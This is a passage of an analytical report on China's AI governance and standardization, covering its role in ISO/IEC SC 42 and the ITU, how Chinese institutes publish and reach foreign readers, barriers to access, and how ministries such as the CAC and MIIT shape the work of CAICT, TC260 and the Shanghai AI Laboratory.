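The form's list of risks is broader than that of China's own generative AI standard. It covers copyright, privacy and unethical content, but also includes the risks that easy access to knowledge could help malicious users with malware or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that people who rely too much on a model could be manipulated. Guidance on a risk is easier to accept than a test that a product can fail. SAC may also have adapted the list to foreign readers, or Alibaba's engineers may have been freer to choose the risks than TC260's drafters were.

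SC 42 gave the project to its working group on trustworthiness, which has an Irish convenor. Work began on 12 February 2025, according to *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body. SAC had planned to circulate a committee draft, the version on which all national bodies comment, by August 2025. SESEC still listed the project at an earlier stage in December, and it had reached the committee stage by May 2026. SAC aims for publication in January 2027, which now looks optimistic.

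### How much influence China has

China's influence in SC 42 looks very different depending on what one counts:

| Measure | Chinese | Total | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes of participating members | 1 | 40 (or 45) | 2–3% | September 2024 |
| Registered experts | 106 | Over 800 | At most 13% | July 2025 for China, September 2024 for the total |
| Convenors of the five main working groups | 2 | 5 | 40%, up from 20% in November 2024 | December 2025 |
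| Reappointed project editors | 2 | 27 | 7% | October 2024 |
| New projects sent to a ballot, by nominated editor's country | 1 | 6 | 17% | October 2024 |
| Publications that Chinese experts led | 6 | 32 | 19% | September 2024 |

The 40% figure is the most striking but also the easiest to misread. Convenors run meetings and can affect which topics get time, but they are supposed to be neutral and can't publish a text that national bodies reject. SC 42 also has joint working groups with other committees, and none of those on the 2024 list had a Chinese convenor. On the same date, Britain, Germany and Japan each had four of the 27 reappointed editorships, and the United States and China each had two.

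Only two of the six publications are full international standards, one on knowledge engineering and one on a process for data quality. Two are technical specifications, on controllability and on measuring how well machine learning classifies things. The last two are technical reports, which survey a subject without setting requirements. China's share has probably fallen since September 2024, because SESEC still counted six in December 2025, while SC 42 had published more, including standards on impact assessment and on auditors of AI management systems.

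Chinese proposals do not always become standards. In October 2018, SC 42 sent two Chinese proposals on big data interfaces and an Indian proposal on big data to a working group for further discussion. The Indian proposal became a project a year later and a published standard in 2022. The committee's history records no later project on big data interfaces.

There is little sign that Western countries single out Chinese proposals. Of the six proposals that the Versailles meeting agreed to put to a ballot, only Japan's faced no objection. An Indian proposal on the quality of generative AI output drew four objections, twice as many as China's. China's proposal had the most abstentions, which may signal polite doubt or just that a country has no expert on the subject.

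The ITU figures are harder to interpret. A Huawei employee chairs one study group, while SG5, SG11 and SG13 have French, Indian and Japanese chairs, respectively. Study groups work from written contributions, so the share from Chinese companies would be a better measure than the number of chairs. A count would also have to separate proposals from approved standards and identify which approved standards are used.

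### The facial recognition dispute

The best-known dispute over China's role began in December 2019, when the *Financial Times* reported, based on leaked ITU documents, that Chinese companies including ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and China Telecom were proposing standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. The newspaper noted that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy because they lack the resources to write their own. The rights group Article 19 complained that hardly any human rights or data protection experts attended the meetings.

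The process was flawed because engineers can agree on how a camera should transmit an image without asking whether the police should use it to follow people, and a standard that describes such uses can make them look routine. According to the ITU's own governance report, civil-society groups and many delegations from poorer countries still lack the money and time to take part. But a standard doesn't give a city cameras or oblige it to buy Chinese ones. Cheap equipment and loans probably did more than the ITU's texts to spread Chinese surveillance technology.

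Chinese companies remained active in this work after the controversy. In 2024, the ITU merged its multimedia group, which had handled much of its visual surveillance work, with its cable television group to form SG21, and Noah Luo of Huawei became chair. In the same period, Huawei and its Chinese partners failed to get the ITU to adopt New IP, a much larger proposal to redesign the internet's basic protocols, which Western governments and internet engineers opposed.

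### What China adopts in return

China also adopts international AI standards as national ones. By July 2025 the mirror committee's international working group had adopted two from SC 42, on AI terminology and on AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42001). These were a small part of the 83 national AI standards that SESEC counted as published at the time. Both were easy choices because shared terms help Chinese companies sell abroad, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organization to assign roles and keep improving its procedures but doesn't define which answers a chatbot may give.

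More often, Chinese drafters borrow from an international text without adopting it. A national standard published in October 2025, GB/T 46347, covers how well organizations manage AI risk. It describes the risk management process as ISO/IEC 23894 does, but the drafters added their own model for grading risks and calculating a product's risk level. SESEC classes the Chinese standard as neither an adoption nor a modification of the international one. A company that follows ISO/IEC 23894 may therefore still have to do a separate assessment for GB/T 46347.

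In December 2025 the mirror committee discussed a national standard on generative AI, which was also the subject of China's own proposal in SC 42. The main drafters came from Alibaba Cloud and had also worked on the international text. One of them said they would keep the international text's framework, but that its technical specifications were unlikely to work in China unchanged. The changes would be too large for the national standard to count even as a modified adoption. Many of the Chinese experts present wanted to publish the national standard before the international one was finished, to gain a first-mover advantage.

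The changes are understandable because national standards have to fit the CAC's rules on political content, which an international committee would be unlikely to adopt. For example, three recent national standards on large language models support the CAC's measures on generative AI and deepfakes. Siemens was the only foreign company to help draft the first two, so foreign influence on such standards is small.

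### Is China capturing the standards bodies?

China appears to have a deliberate strategy for international AI standardization. SESEC's *China AI Policies and Standardizations* (2025) notes that China's 2025 action plan for global AI governance names the ITU and ISO/IEC as places to seek consensus on standards. The mirror committee wants to turn Chinese standards into international ones, submit more proposals and take leading posts in governance, trustworthiness and data, and it now holds the data post. It also plans to promote its AI benchmarks abroad, including ways to evaluate artificial general intelligence. Because a ministry nominates people from both state institutes and private companies, China can pursue such a plan more consistently than a country where each company decides for itself.

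China has so far come nowhere near capturing SC 42. It has one vote, its published work there is mostly technical groundwork, and Americans still provide the chair and the secretariat. Leading a fair number of projects is to be expected of an active member with a large industry. The second convenorship is the strongest sign of China's growing influence, but its effect will only become clear from what the data group publishes over the next few years.

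The generative AI project also weakens the idea that China is exporting its domestic rules through SC 42, because the Chinese drafters expect to need different requirements at home. They can still shape which risks the international standard lists, how it divides responsibility and which terms it uses. This influence is easy to overlook, and it can last because later standards tend to reuse the terms of earlier ones.

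Even a successful proposal may have little effect. The ITU's governance report describes the adoption of formal AI standards as "the exception rather than the rule", since many firms prefer faster, unofficial frameworks from industry. It also reports that staff of large technology companies have a disproportionate influence on committees, a concern that applies to both Alibaba and Microsoft. But a standard that few companies use voluntarily can still matter if a government writes it into a law or a purchasing contract. World Trade Organization rules encourage members to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

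Neither China nor the United States has yet made frontier risk a main subject in SC 42. None of the five Chinese-led projects under way there in December 2025 was devoted to it, although the form for the generative AI project mentioned weapons. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced that an ANSI-accredited US standards developer had begun its own framework in June 2026 for managing risks from the most advanced general-purpose models, including cyber and biological threats. If the Americans later bring that framework to SC 42, CESI could send experts from the Shanghai AI Laboratory to the drafting meetings. They could propose their own tests and risk zones, but would need other countries' votes to get them accepted.

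## What foreign researchers can and cannot see

Most Chinese institutes write about AI governance mainly for domestic readers, although CESI's delegates to ISO and IEC write for foreign ones. How much of the institutes' work reaches other countries depends on its language, where they post it, and whether one of a handful of intermediaries circulates it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's English papers on frontier risk reach the most readers abroad. Foreign readers see much less of the routine testing and content control, and almost nothing of the private advice experts give ministries.

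### Where the institutions publish

| Channel | Example | Main publishers | What a foreign reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English papers, mostly on the preprint server arXiv | The two reports on tests under the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Shanghai AI Laboratory, universities, sometimes CAICT with companies | Methods, named models and scores |
| Official English versions | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework | TC260, AIIA, CnAISDA | The full text, sometimes worded differently from the Chinese |
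| Chinese reports and standards online | CAICT's 58-page safety report of November 2025 | CAICT, TC260, CESI | The full text, for those who read Chinese |
| Notices, often on the messaging app WeChat | CAICT's call for companies to join its 2026 safety tests | CAICT, AIIA, CNCERT | Short announcements that are easy to miss |
| Anonymised test results | CAICT's benchmark rounds | CAICT | Scores without the names of the models |
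| Internal advice | Gao Wen's briefing to the Politburo in 2018 | Senior experts at many institutions | At best a date and a theme |

Institutions usually choose a channel to suit their audience. The laboratory's researchers want recognition from other scientists, who read English, while CAICT's main readers are officials and companies in China.

Some Chinese records are more open than their Western equivalents. In 2025 Kendra Schaefer analysed the 3,739 generative AI tools then listed in China's public algorithm registry. She pointed out, in a passage that ChinAI quoted, that the United States has no definitive list of this kind.

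### Who carries the work abroad

CSET translates whole documents, so it is often the best English source for exact wording, but the delay varies. According to CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, its English version of TC260's requirements for generative AI services appeared five weeks after the original came out in February 2024. Its translation of MIIT's July 2024 guidelines on building a system of AI standards took 15 months to appear.

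A translation can also appear after the original is out of date. *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a summer digest from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, listed a new CSET translation of draft rules on AI ethics reviews. These were apparently the rules that MIIT and nine other institutions had already finalized in April. According to AI Safety in China, the draft told institutions to set up ethics committees only "where conditions permit", and the final version dropped that condition.

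Even a major report from a ministry's main AI institute may reach English readers as a partial translation of its slides. Jeffrey Ding lets readers of his ChinAI newsletter vote on what he translates, and they chose CAICT's 2025 safety report by a wide margin. He worked from a slide version, had translated half of it when he published the first issue, and asked for volunteers to help with the full report.

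DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, mostly adds expert commentary. It explained CnAISDA to English-speaking readers five days before the launch event in Paris. The Carnegie Endowment and SESEC provide information that translated documents don't contain. Singer and colleagues used interviews to reconstruct how CnAISDA came about, and SESEC's reports on standards meetings include objections that would not appear in a finished standard.

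Western work reaches China much faster than Chinese work reaches the West. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that a popular WeChat account summarized an essay on AI risk by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, the day after he published it. CAICT's 2025 report cites Stanford's AI Index and a German research centre's working paper on jailbreaks. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, said in a 2024 Carnegie Council podcast that Chinese experts followed European legislation and OpenAI's safety work daily, while their foreign counterparts often knew very little about China.

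### Concordia AI as observer and participant

Concordia AI has probably done more than any other organization to narrow that gap. It works from Beijing and describes itself as a social enterprise. It publishes a newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, and an annual report. According to the newsletter, the 2026 report came out on 14 July with an interactive website. Concordia AI also maintains a database of more than 700 technical safety papers that Chinese authors published between April 2023 and November 2025.

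The database averages about 22 papers a month. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an earlier edition of the annual report, counted nearly 15 a month over the previous half-year and attributed a substantial portion of them to 11 research groups. The higher average suggests the field has grown, though Concordia AI may also have become better at finding papers or changed what it counts.

Concordia AI also takes part in the work it reports on. It wrote the frontier risk framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and TC260 has admitted Concordia AI to WG9, which the laboratory's director chairs. One of its leaders, Kwan Yee Ng, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In 2023 the organization publicly argued for inviting China to the Bletchley summit. Its coverage of WG9 and the framework is therefore informed but not independent.

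There is little sign that this has turned the newsletter into a mouthpiece. It reported that TC260 had dropped catastrophic risks from the generative AI standard, and that CAICT had given loss of control a medium-to-low priority. Concordia AI's selection of material is the bigger problem. Ng told the Carnegie Council that the annual report focused on "material that was oriented toward these kinds of risks", meaning misuse of advanced models and loss of human control. The report left out military uses. Tse said it was mainly meant to inform foreigners and help cooperation, and that Concordia AI had consulted experts and supporters in China to check that it matched their understanding. Informing foreigners and helping cooperation are reasonable aims, but a report with those aims will contain more evidence of shared concern than of differences.

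Ng's 2024 talk *AI Policy in China* shows the effect. She told her audience that Chinese regulators had so far concentrated on social stability and data security. But her slide on TC260's first framework marked the frontier safety risks in red, and the talk also included a quotation about AI becoming uncontrollable. Even if everything on the slide was accurate, a listener might remember frontier safety as a larger part of the framework than it is.

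Concordia AI's choices also reach readers through other publications. *The Economist* has cited its database, and Ding used the newsletter's April 2024 issue for background on CAICT's benchmark. A claim that appears in several places may therefore come from a single newsletter.

### How a translation can change a finding

In 2022 a Chinese local government described "errors in wording" in official documents as a sign of "inadequate cybersecurity defences". Brussee (2026) explains in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* that Chinese officials also apply the term "cybersecurity" to online content that could provoke a crisis of public opinion. An embarrassing notice on a government website is a failure of security (*anquan*) in that sense, though an English reader might suspect a bad translation.

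The *anquan* assessment under China's generative AI standard is mostly about the content of a chatbot's training data and answers. If a Chinese company announces that its chatbot has passed and the translator writes "security", a foreign engineer will assume that testers tried to break into the system. If the translator writes "safety", an AI researcher may imagine tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a weapon.

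Either English word can mislead, though neither is wrong. A foreign official who assumed that China's 1,245 filed services had all been tested for severe risk would greatly overestimate what China has tested. One who dismissed the filings as pure censorship would overlook the questions on discrimination and privacy. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) makes a related objection to claims that Chinese and American developers are converging on safeguards. It accepts the case for dialogue about catastrophic risks but warns that the party's political goals remain central to what the Chinese state means by safety.

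### Barriers to access

Foreign researchers often can't open Chinese government websites. In November 2025, Vincent Brussee of Leiden University tried to reach all 13,508 of them through home internet connections in 14 locations. The share that loaded normally was 91.3% from Shanghai, 66.4% from Hong Kong and 46.7% from the Netherlands.

Most of the failures to load the websites were probably not deliberate. Between 38% and 40% of requests from outside mainland China timed out, apparently because of bottlenecks deep inside the Chinese network. In Brussee's tests from the United States, deliberate blocking affected at least 8.3% of the websites and perhaps 10.5%. Anhui province has consistently blocked foreign visitors to its websites since October 2022. Local officials have a motive to block foreign access because central inspectors can fail a website for leaking secrets or causing serious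 public criticism, but do not check whether it works abroad.

These barriers are probably less serious for AI governance than for research on local government, because national websites performed better than local ones. Brussee tested only government websites, so his figures don't measure how easily foreigners can reach the websites of institutes such as CAICT. MERICS, the Mercator Institute for China Studies, warned in 2024 that the authorities were publishing less, especially on technology policy, a problem that affects Chinese researchers as much as foreign ones.

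Foreign access to Chinese academic databases has improved since the best-known cut-off, in 2023. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* (2023) reported that China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a portal estimated to hold over 90% of the country's scholarly publications, restricted foreign universities' access on 1 April that year. The library service CrossAsia told its users that the suspension covered dissertations, conference papers, census data and statistical yearbooks, but not journals. According to CDL's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024), a notice from the University of California's digital library, access began to return in March 2024 and the dissertations were fully available by April. CNKI had also removed some journal articles while it reviewed their copyright. These no longer appeared in searches, so a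 researcher might not know they were missing.

Company records remain harder to use. The business database Qichacha cut off foreign users in 2022–23, and a competitor, Aiqicha, shows visitors from outside mainland China a notice that their region is not supported. Such records could show, for example, who owns a firm that sells safety tests.

The cost of standards is a smaller obstacle. Chinese law requires mandatory standards to be published free of charge and encourages the same for recommended ones. But ISO and IEC sell their standards, and their copyright limits how much China can post of those it adopts. Associations may also charge for group standards.

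American restrictions also interfere with scientific contact. In March 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, announced that it would reject papers from any institution under US sanctions. It withdrew the rule on 27 March after China's largest federation of technology professionals called a boycott, Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS apologized and said it had issued the policy in error. Its current policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, bars people and institutions on the Specially Designated Nationals list, which is much narrower. BAAI is on the Entity List, which concerns exports, and this should not by itself prevent its researchers from submitting a paper.

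The dispute continued after the reversal. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported in April that Chinese professional bodies had withdrawn travel funding for the conference and that some Chinese scientists had refused to help with peer review. Foreign researchers can still read these scientists' papers online, but they will have fewer chances to ask them about what the papers leave out.

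### How often foreigners cite Chinese work

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often foreign researchers cite Chinese AI safety papers. Figures for science as a whole suggest that the rate may be low. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) finds that, across disciplines, Chinese researchers are far more inclined to cite American work than the reverse, and that Americans show almost no tendency to cite Chinese work.

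*China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) quotes a Japanese government institute's finding that 62% of citations to China's most-cited papers came from within China, compared with 24% for the United States. Part of the difference is due to volume. If Chinese authors wrote 30% of the world's papers and nobody cared where a paper came from, 30% of the citations to any paper would still come from China. The paper's title indicates that Chinese researchers' preference for domestic work is declining.

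Concordia AI's database could be used to measure whether foreign researchers overlook Chinese AI safety papers. Someone could record where the researchers who cite its papers work, then compare the results with those for foreign papers of the same age on the same topics. Until then, the general figures are only a reason to suspect that Chinese safety papers are overlooked abroad.

### What outsiders tend to overestimate

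English-language sources make frontier risk look more central to Chinese AI governance than it is. Foreign scientists can read the Shanghai AI Laboratory's experiments on self-replication in English, and they care about the subject. But companies don't publish the question banks they prepare for their filings, so a count of public documents would give the 700 papers in Concordia AI's database far more weight than the tests behind more than 1,200 filed services.

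Human rights organizations correct part of this picture. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) highlights a study that found political requirements are increasingly part of China's technical standards for generative AI. But people who read only such sources would learn little about malware tests or backdoors. Routine product testing gets the least attention from either side, although it makes up much of CAICT's work.

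New projects also attract more interest than old ones. In October 2024 IAPS listed Flames, a value alignment benchmark, among the Shanghai AI Laboratory's relevant safety work, although the benchmark's page was already dormant. Two months later the testing group SuperCLUE published a new safety benchmark with a police ministry institute. Ding found it while checking on the group's older benchmark.

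Scientists' public statements can also mislead foreign researchers. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that experts have considerable freedom to comment while the leadership has no settled view, so what they say is some evidence of what they think. It also says it is plausible that some of them speak partly to join a global circle of far-sighted scientists. A warning at an international conference is therefore weaker evidence of an institution's priorities than the institution's test programme.

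### How to check a claim

Take the claim that China requires developers to test AI models for deception and self-replication. It is false as of late 2026, but someone could easily arrive at it from genuine documents. These checks would expose the mistake:

1. Find the original Chinese document. The likely source is TC260-003, the technical document of February 2024, which mentioned both dangers.
2. Check its legal force and look for a later version. TC260-003 was formally guidance, and the national standard that followed in 2025 left the passage out.
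3. Find out what a company actually has to do. Even the 2024 document only told providers to pay attention to these dangers, and set no test or pass mark.
4. Read the list of risks behind the word *anquan*. The 31 risks in the national standard include neither deception by a model nor self-replication.
5. Trace secondary sources to their origin. An article from spring 2024 may repeat the claim in good faith, and five articles based on it are still one source.
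6. Look for results, such as named scores or a penalty. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published tests for both dangers, but developers take part in no such test as a condition of launch.

Some claims, such as those about an institution's advice to a ministry, cannot be checked against a public document. They may still be true, but their credibility depends on who reported them, how that person could know, and whether the institution later acted consistently with them.

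## How ties to ministries shape research, publication and influence

Outsiders can see little of the private advice institutes give ministries, but they can compare what an institute studies with what its supervising ministry wants. The two match closely when the work sets obligations for companies, and much less closely in exploratory research. Institutes have published unfavorable results about leading Chinese companies' models, but their public criticism mostly concerns products and seldom the decisions of the ministries above them.

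| Body | Supervisor | Money | Head | What it tests | What it publishes | Force of its output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT, with AIIA | MIIT | Probably state funds and service income | Yu Xiaohui runs both; MIIT would normally appoint CAICT's president | Commercial models, coding tools, agents | Reports, pledges, scores mostly without model names | Voluntary, but a source for standards |
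| TC260 | SAC formally; the CAC steers its AI work | Members supply the experts; CESI houses the secretariat | SAC approves the committee's make-up | Nothing itself; writes tests that companies run | Standards, guides, frameworks | From advice to a practical condition for launch |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai government, its founder | Partly the city, possibly also the central government | Zhou Bowen; unclear who appoints the director | Cyberattacks, deception, persuasion, self-replication | Papers that name other developers' models | None |
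| MIIT's AI standards committee | MIIT | Members supply the experts | Zheng Zhiming, a mathematician | Nothing itself | Industry standards | Voluntary |
| CnAISDA | No ministry has publicly taken responsibility | None known | No director | Nothing itself | Statements, accounts of meetings | None |

### Money and appointments

A ministry normally appoints the heads of the institutes directly under it, so CAICT's president has good reason to stay on friendly terms with MIIT. University presidents are generally party officials, and Singer and colleagues write that this keeps research priorities in line with national objectives. Individual professors can still be blunt. Andrew Yao warned an audience in Shanghai that AI might eliminate humanity, but he also has a public letter from Xi praising his scientific work. A junior researcher without that standing would risk more by saying the same thing.

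The Shanghai AI Laboratory's directors have had careers in industry. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of SenseTime, ran it until his death in late 2023. Zhou, who spent many years at IBM, had succeeded him by mid-2024.

A state-affiliated institute may get little of its budget from direct state funding. The China Academy of Industrial Internet, a state institute that works on connected factories, budgeted for 805 million yuan (over $110 million) in 2026. Only 4.4% of this was a new state appropriation, which was nearly a quarter smaller than the year before. Operating income made up 67.7%, and most of the rest came from earlier years. CAICT's finances may be quite different, but if it also relied mainly on operating income, losing customers would hurt it more than a smaller grant. However, operating income can include payment for work commissioned by a ministry,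 so the ministry that supervises an institute may also be one of its customers.

### What the institutes study

CAICT's research mostly fits MIIT's task of building up the industry. In early 2024, an MIIT laboratory inside CAICT began a project on testing artificial general intelligence, and one of its aims was to find applications for the technology. CAICT's first tests of AI agents, that April, mainly measured how well they planned, used tools and served their users. The "deep alignment" project, which aimed to align general-purpose AI with human values, was further from the ministry's usual interests. AIIA announced it in October 2023, with CAICT's involvement, and promised a practical guide and assessment tools. A year later, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* had found no results from the project.

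MIIT's mandate doesn't prevent CAICT from studying deception and loss of control, since CAICT later added both to its benchmark. The mandate may explain why results on coding tools and phone agents came first, but one slow project is weak evidence of its influence.

TC260's test for chatbots likewise reflects the CAC's concern with content, but its advisory frameworks cover much more, including employment, which is largely outside the CAC's remit. In a May 2026 discussion on ChinaTalk, Matt Sheehan recalled that version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework warned that AI could lower the value of labour relative to capital and disrupt society. Version 1.0 had discussed jobs only vaguely.

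The difference probably arises because a framework is not binding, while a standard can determine whether a company may launch a chatbot. A framework's drafters can therefore raise a subject before the ministries have agreed on a policy. People involved in version 2.0 told Sheehan that this was the case for misuse and loss of control. A standard leaves less room for open questions.

The city government that founded the Shanghai laboratory has different interests. Graylin and colleagues report that superiors judge China's regional leaders on jobs, business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. The laboratory's models could help with the first three. Its tests of self-replication do little for any of the four except innovation, so the city apparently lets the laboratory choose some of its own research topics.

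Zhou's interest in frontier risk is part of the explanation, but researchers there were working on it before he became prominent in the role. In January 2024 they published *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond*, a survey that tested whether models would help users make dangerous compounds.

The laboratory's work for regulators is more conventional. It leads the evaluation group under the CAC's industry association, where it has contributed to texts on assessing generative AI services and protecting personal information, both of which are central to the CAC's existing rules. The same researchers can therefore have quite different agendas, depending on whom they work for.

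The CAC also affects research that it doesn't direct. Sheehan believes that Chinese developers test far less for frontier risks than American ones, partly because they already have heavy compliance duties and are reluctant to add voluntary tests. American developers have historically had few such duties and more energy for voluntary work. If he is right, compulsory content tests can crowd out tests for weapons risks even when no official objects to testing for those risks.

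### What they publish and what they hold back

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers state institutions as well as government offices. Both must check information for secrets before publishing it, and their staff need approval to travel abroad if their posts involve state secrets. The revision also requires both to protect "work secrets", which are unclassified but could do some harm if leaked. A draft opinion for a ministry or a list of companies that failed a test might qualify. Because the definition is so loose, a cautious manager has grounds to withhold a result without being ordered to.

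These rules haven't prevented institutes from publishing on severe risks. The Shanghai laboratory, for example, has published papers on self-replication. But each institution's omissions tend to protect it or the companies it depends on. CAICT keeps its scores anonymous, which shields the companies that volunteer for its tests. The laboratory never has to publish a bad result about its own models, and the CAC doesn't disclose refused filings, so outsiders can't compare its decisions.

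The laboratory is also much more open about its own science than about its work for the regulator. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found no description online of the two texts the laboratory contributed to under the CAC's association, so it relied on a conference talk by a laboratory leader. An institute's reputation for openness is therefore a poor guide to how open it will be about a particular document, which also depends on the client.

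Some subjects are sensitive whoever the client is. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, said that people in China can mention terrorism or organized crime on social media only in connection with arrests the authorities have announced. Writing about misuse means discussing who might misuse a model, so this might help explain why CAICT's 2025 safety report left out chemical and biological weapons even though CAICT's president had warned about them.

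Sheehan suggested another explanation for the missing chapter, which is that China worries less than the United States about attacks by foreign terrorists. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official responsible for China policy, disagreed and described the party as preoccupied with worst cases. He thought Chinese officials had made different assumptions about how much AI adds to existing dangers. The chapter's absence from the report isn't enough evidence to tell which of them is right.

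### How their work reaches decisions

The best-documented way for these institutions to gain influence is to join drafting teams. CESI and CNCERT headed the drafting lists for TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI and for the national standard that followed. The standard kept the 90% pass mark and the 31 risks from the requirements, so wording from a technical document with little formal force now affects which chatbots reach the public.

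The drafters dropped the warning about deception, self-replication and weapons, although most of the institutions that knew about these dangers were still involved in the drafting. Taking part seems to give a drafter little more than a chance to be heard.

City institutions also have seats on national standards groups. In July 2023, Qiao Yu of the Shanghai laboratory became leader of the large-model group within the national body that coordinates AI standards. The other six members were Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, iFlytek, 360 and China Mobile. Although the laboratory belongs to no ministry, it could bring its knowledge of testing to the group.

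Advisers are a second route for policy ideas. Singer and colleagues describe academics as a main channel for such ideas in China, since many advise senior party leaders. Gao Wen, who briefed the Politburo in 2018, also wrote in a party newspaper about how to keep AI under human control. In 2021, Xue Lan's advisory body published ethical norms that asked people to ensure AI is "always under human control". Xi used almost the same words at WAIC five years later.

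Xi's speechwriters could have found the idea in many places, so this is weak evidence of influence. It does show that an adviser's phrase can be acceptable to top leaders, which matters to officials looking for language their superiors won't reject.

Ministries may also borrow staff from their institutes, a common practice in Chinese government. A researcher on loan to MIIT could write part of a regulation without CAICT being named in it. Lists of drafters therefore understate how much institutes contribute to government texts. For standards, the lists probably exaggerate the role of some organizations, since a company can join a drafting team mainly to be listed as a drafter.

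An institute can also filter what reaches companies. In March 2024, CAICT and Concordia AI asked for examples of good practice in managing frontier risk. Their list included securing model weights, reporting vulnerabilities, and policies like Anthropic's, which promise certain safeguards once a model crosses a risk threshold. Nine months later, CAICT published AIIA's safety commitments without any such promise, although it knew of policies that made one. Perhaps MIIT preferred a softer text, or perhaps some of the 17 companies that signed would have refused a stricter one.

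### The CAC, MIIT and their standards committees

The CAC and MIIT turn technical work into standards through separate channels. For version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, CNCERT assembled research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to the official notice that Geopolitechs translated. TC260 then issued the framework. MIIT can use CAICT and AIIA for research and pledges, and in December 2024 it announced its own AI standards committee, MIIT/TC01.

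The AI standardization technical committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) covers model evaluation, datasets, software platforms, large language models and AI risk management, according to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI standardization technical committee* (2024). Its 41 members include executives from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Feng linked its creation to a plan for 50 sets of AI standards by 2026 in *Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent execs among Big Tech members*. More than 500 people attended the committee's meeting in Beijing on 31 December 2025, where MIIT's chief engineer, Xie Shaofeng, told it to clarify its new tasks, according to SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*.

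CAICT's exact role in the committee is unclear, but it would be an obvious choice for much of the work because it is already leading an industry standard on managing AI risk.

MIIT also has a strong position in the national standards system. SC42, the committee for general AI standards, is part of TC28, a larger committee on information technology. SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026) lists an MIIT official as TC28's chair and three more as vice-chairs. The other two vice-chairs come from the Central Military Commission's equipment department and the defence industry regulator. A foreign institute working with SC42, even on a harmless subject like terminology, would therefore be dealing with part of a committee that has military officials in senior positions.

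The two ministries seem to give companies different roles in their committees. All five leaders of TC260's WG9 come from state-affiliated institutions. MIIT's new committee on humanoid robots has an MIIT chair, but four of its deputy chairs come from companies, including Unitree and AGIBOT, according to SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026). Companies also help write TC260's texts, but robot makers with a deputy chair on MIIT's committee can raise disagreements as part of its leadership.

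#### How far the rivalry goes

TC260, the committee that the CAC uses to shape AI standards, relies on MIIT's staff for its daily business, so the conflict between the CAC and MIIT is easy to overstate. TC260's secretariat is at CESI, an MIIT institute also known as the ministry's Fourth Electronics Research Institute, as CSET's translation of CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2021) notes. CAICT's Wei Kai is also a vice-chair of WG9.

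The ministries also sign documents together. When MIIT asked for comments on its guidelines for AI standards in January 2024, its science and technology department was the only author. The CAC's party office was also an author of the final edition later that year. The change means that MIIT's plan for AI standards needed, or at least gained, the CAC's consent. It doesn't prove there was a dispute, because a ministry often drafts a text before it collects signatures from others.

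#### What it costs and what it yields

Much of the burden of overlapping standards falls on companies. Risk management alone is the subject of a national standard from 2025, CAICT's planned industry standard, and WG9's plan to assess how mature a company's safety work is. Industry standards are not supposed to cover the same ground as recommended national ones, but a developer may still have to compare all three texts to find out whether one set of procedures satisfies them. Start-ups probably can't send engineers to every committee, as Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei can.

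MIIT's committee, MIIT/TC01, has reduced overlap in one part of its field. SESEC reports that Wen Ku, who chairs the China Communications Standards Association and advises the committee, said the two bodies review proposals together at an early stage and have divided the work between them. The same arrangement with WG9 would be more useful, because WG9 answers to a different part of the government and the committee and WG9 are less likely to notice an overlap by chance.

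Having two channels helps because a subject can advance in one when the other neglects it. CAICT added deception to its benchmark while the CAC's filing test still had no question about it. Competition may also have made the institutes faster, as it seems to have done when several issued advice on OpenClaw within weeks. Paul Triolo regards overlapping institutions as China's normal way of governing strategic technologies, including semiconductors and biotechnology, and sees increasing specialization among those that work on AI safety. The Shanghai laboratory and TC260 fit that description, since they do quite different things, but specialization is harder to see in three texts on risk management.

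### Can institutes criticise their own side?

State-affiliated institutes sometimes publish unfavourable findings about companies the government favours, although sceptics argue that they can't criticise these companies or government policy. CAICT named DeepSeek's R1 model when it reported sensitive content in the model's reasoning, even though Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as a national champion that the state now partly owns. The Shanghai laboratory named models from ByteDance and Moonshot that went on accepting malicious code after a warning.

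This candour has limits. The CAC wants companies to remove sensitive content, so CAICT could criticise DeepSeek on this point in line with official policy. Ant Group, CAICT's partner in that test, also develops its own models. When CAICT tested whether coding models would help with malware, which the filing test doesn't cover, it withheld most of the names.

Policy is harder to criticise in public. Version 2.0 of TC260's framework warns that workers might lose out to owners of capital, which makes it the most likely example of an unwelcome publication, since China is promoting AI throughout the economy under the slogan "AI+". It is still a poor example of dissent, because the CAC guided and approved the framework, and the warning points out a drawback of the policy without saying that the policy is wrong.

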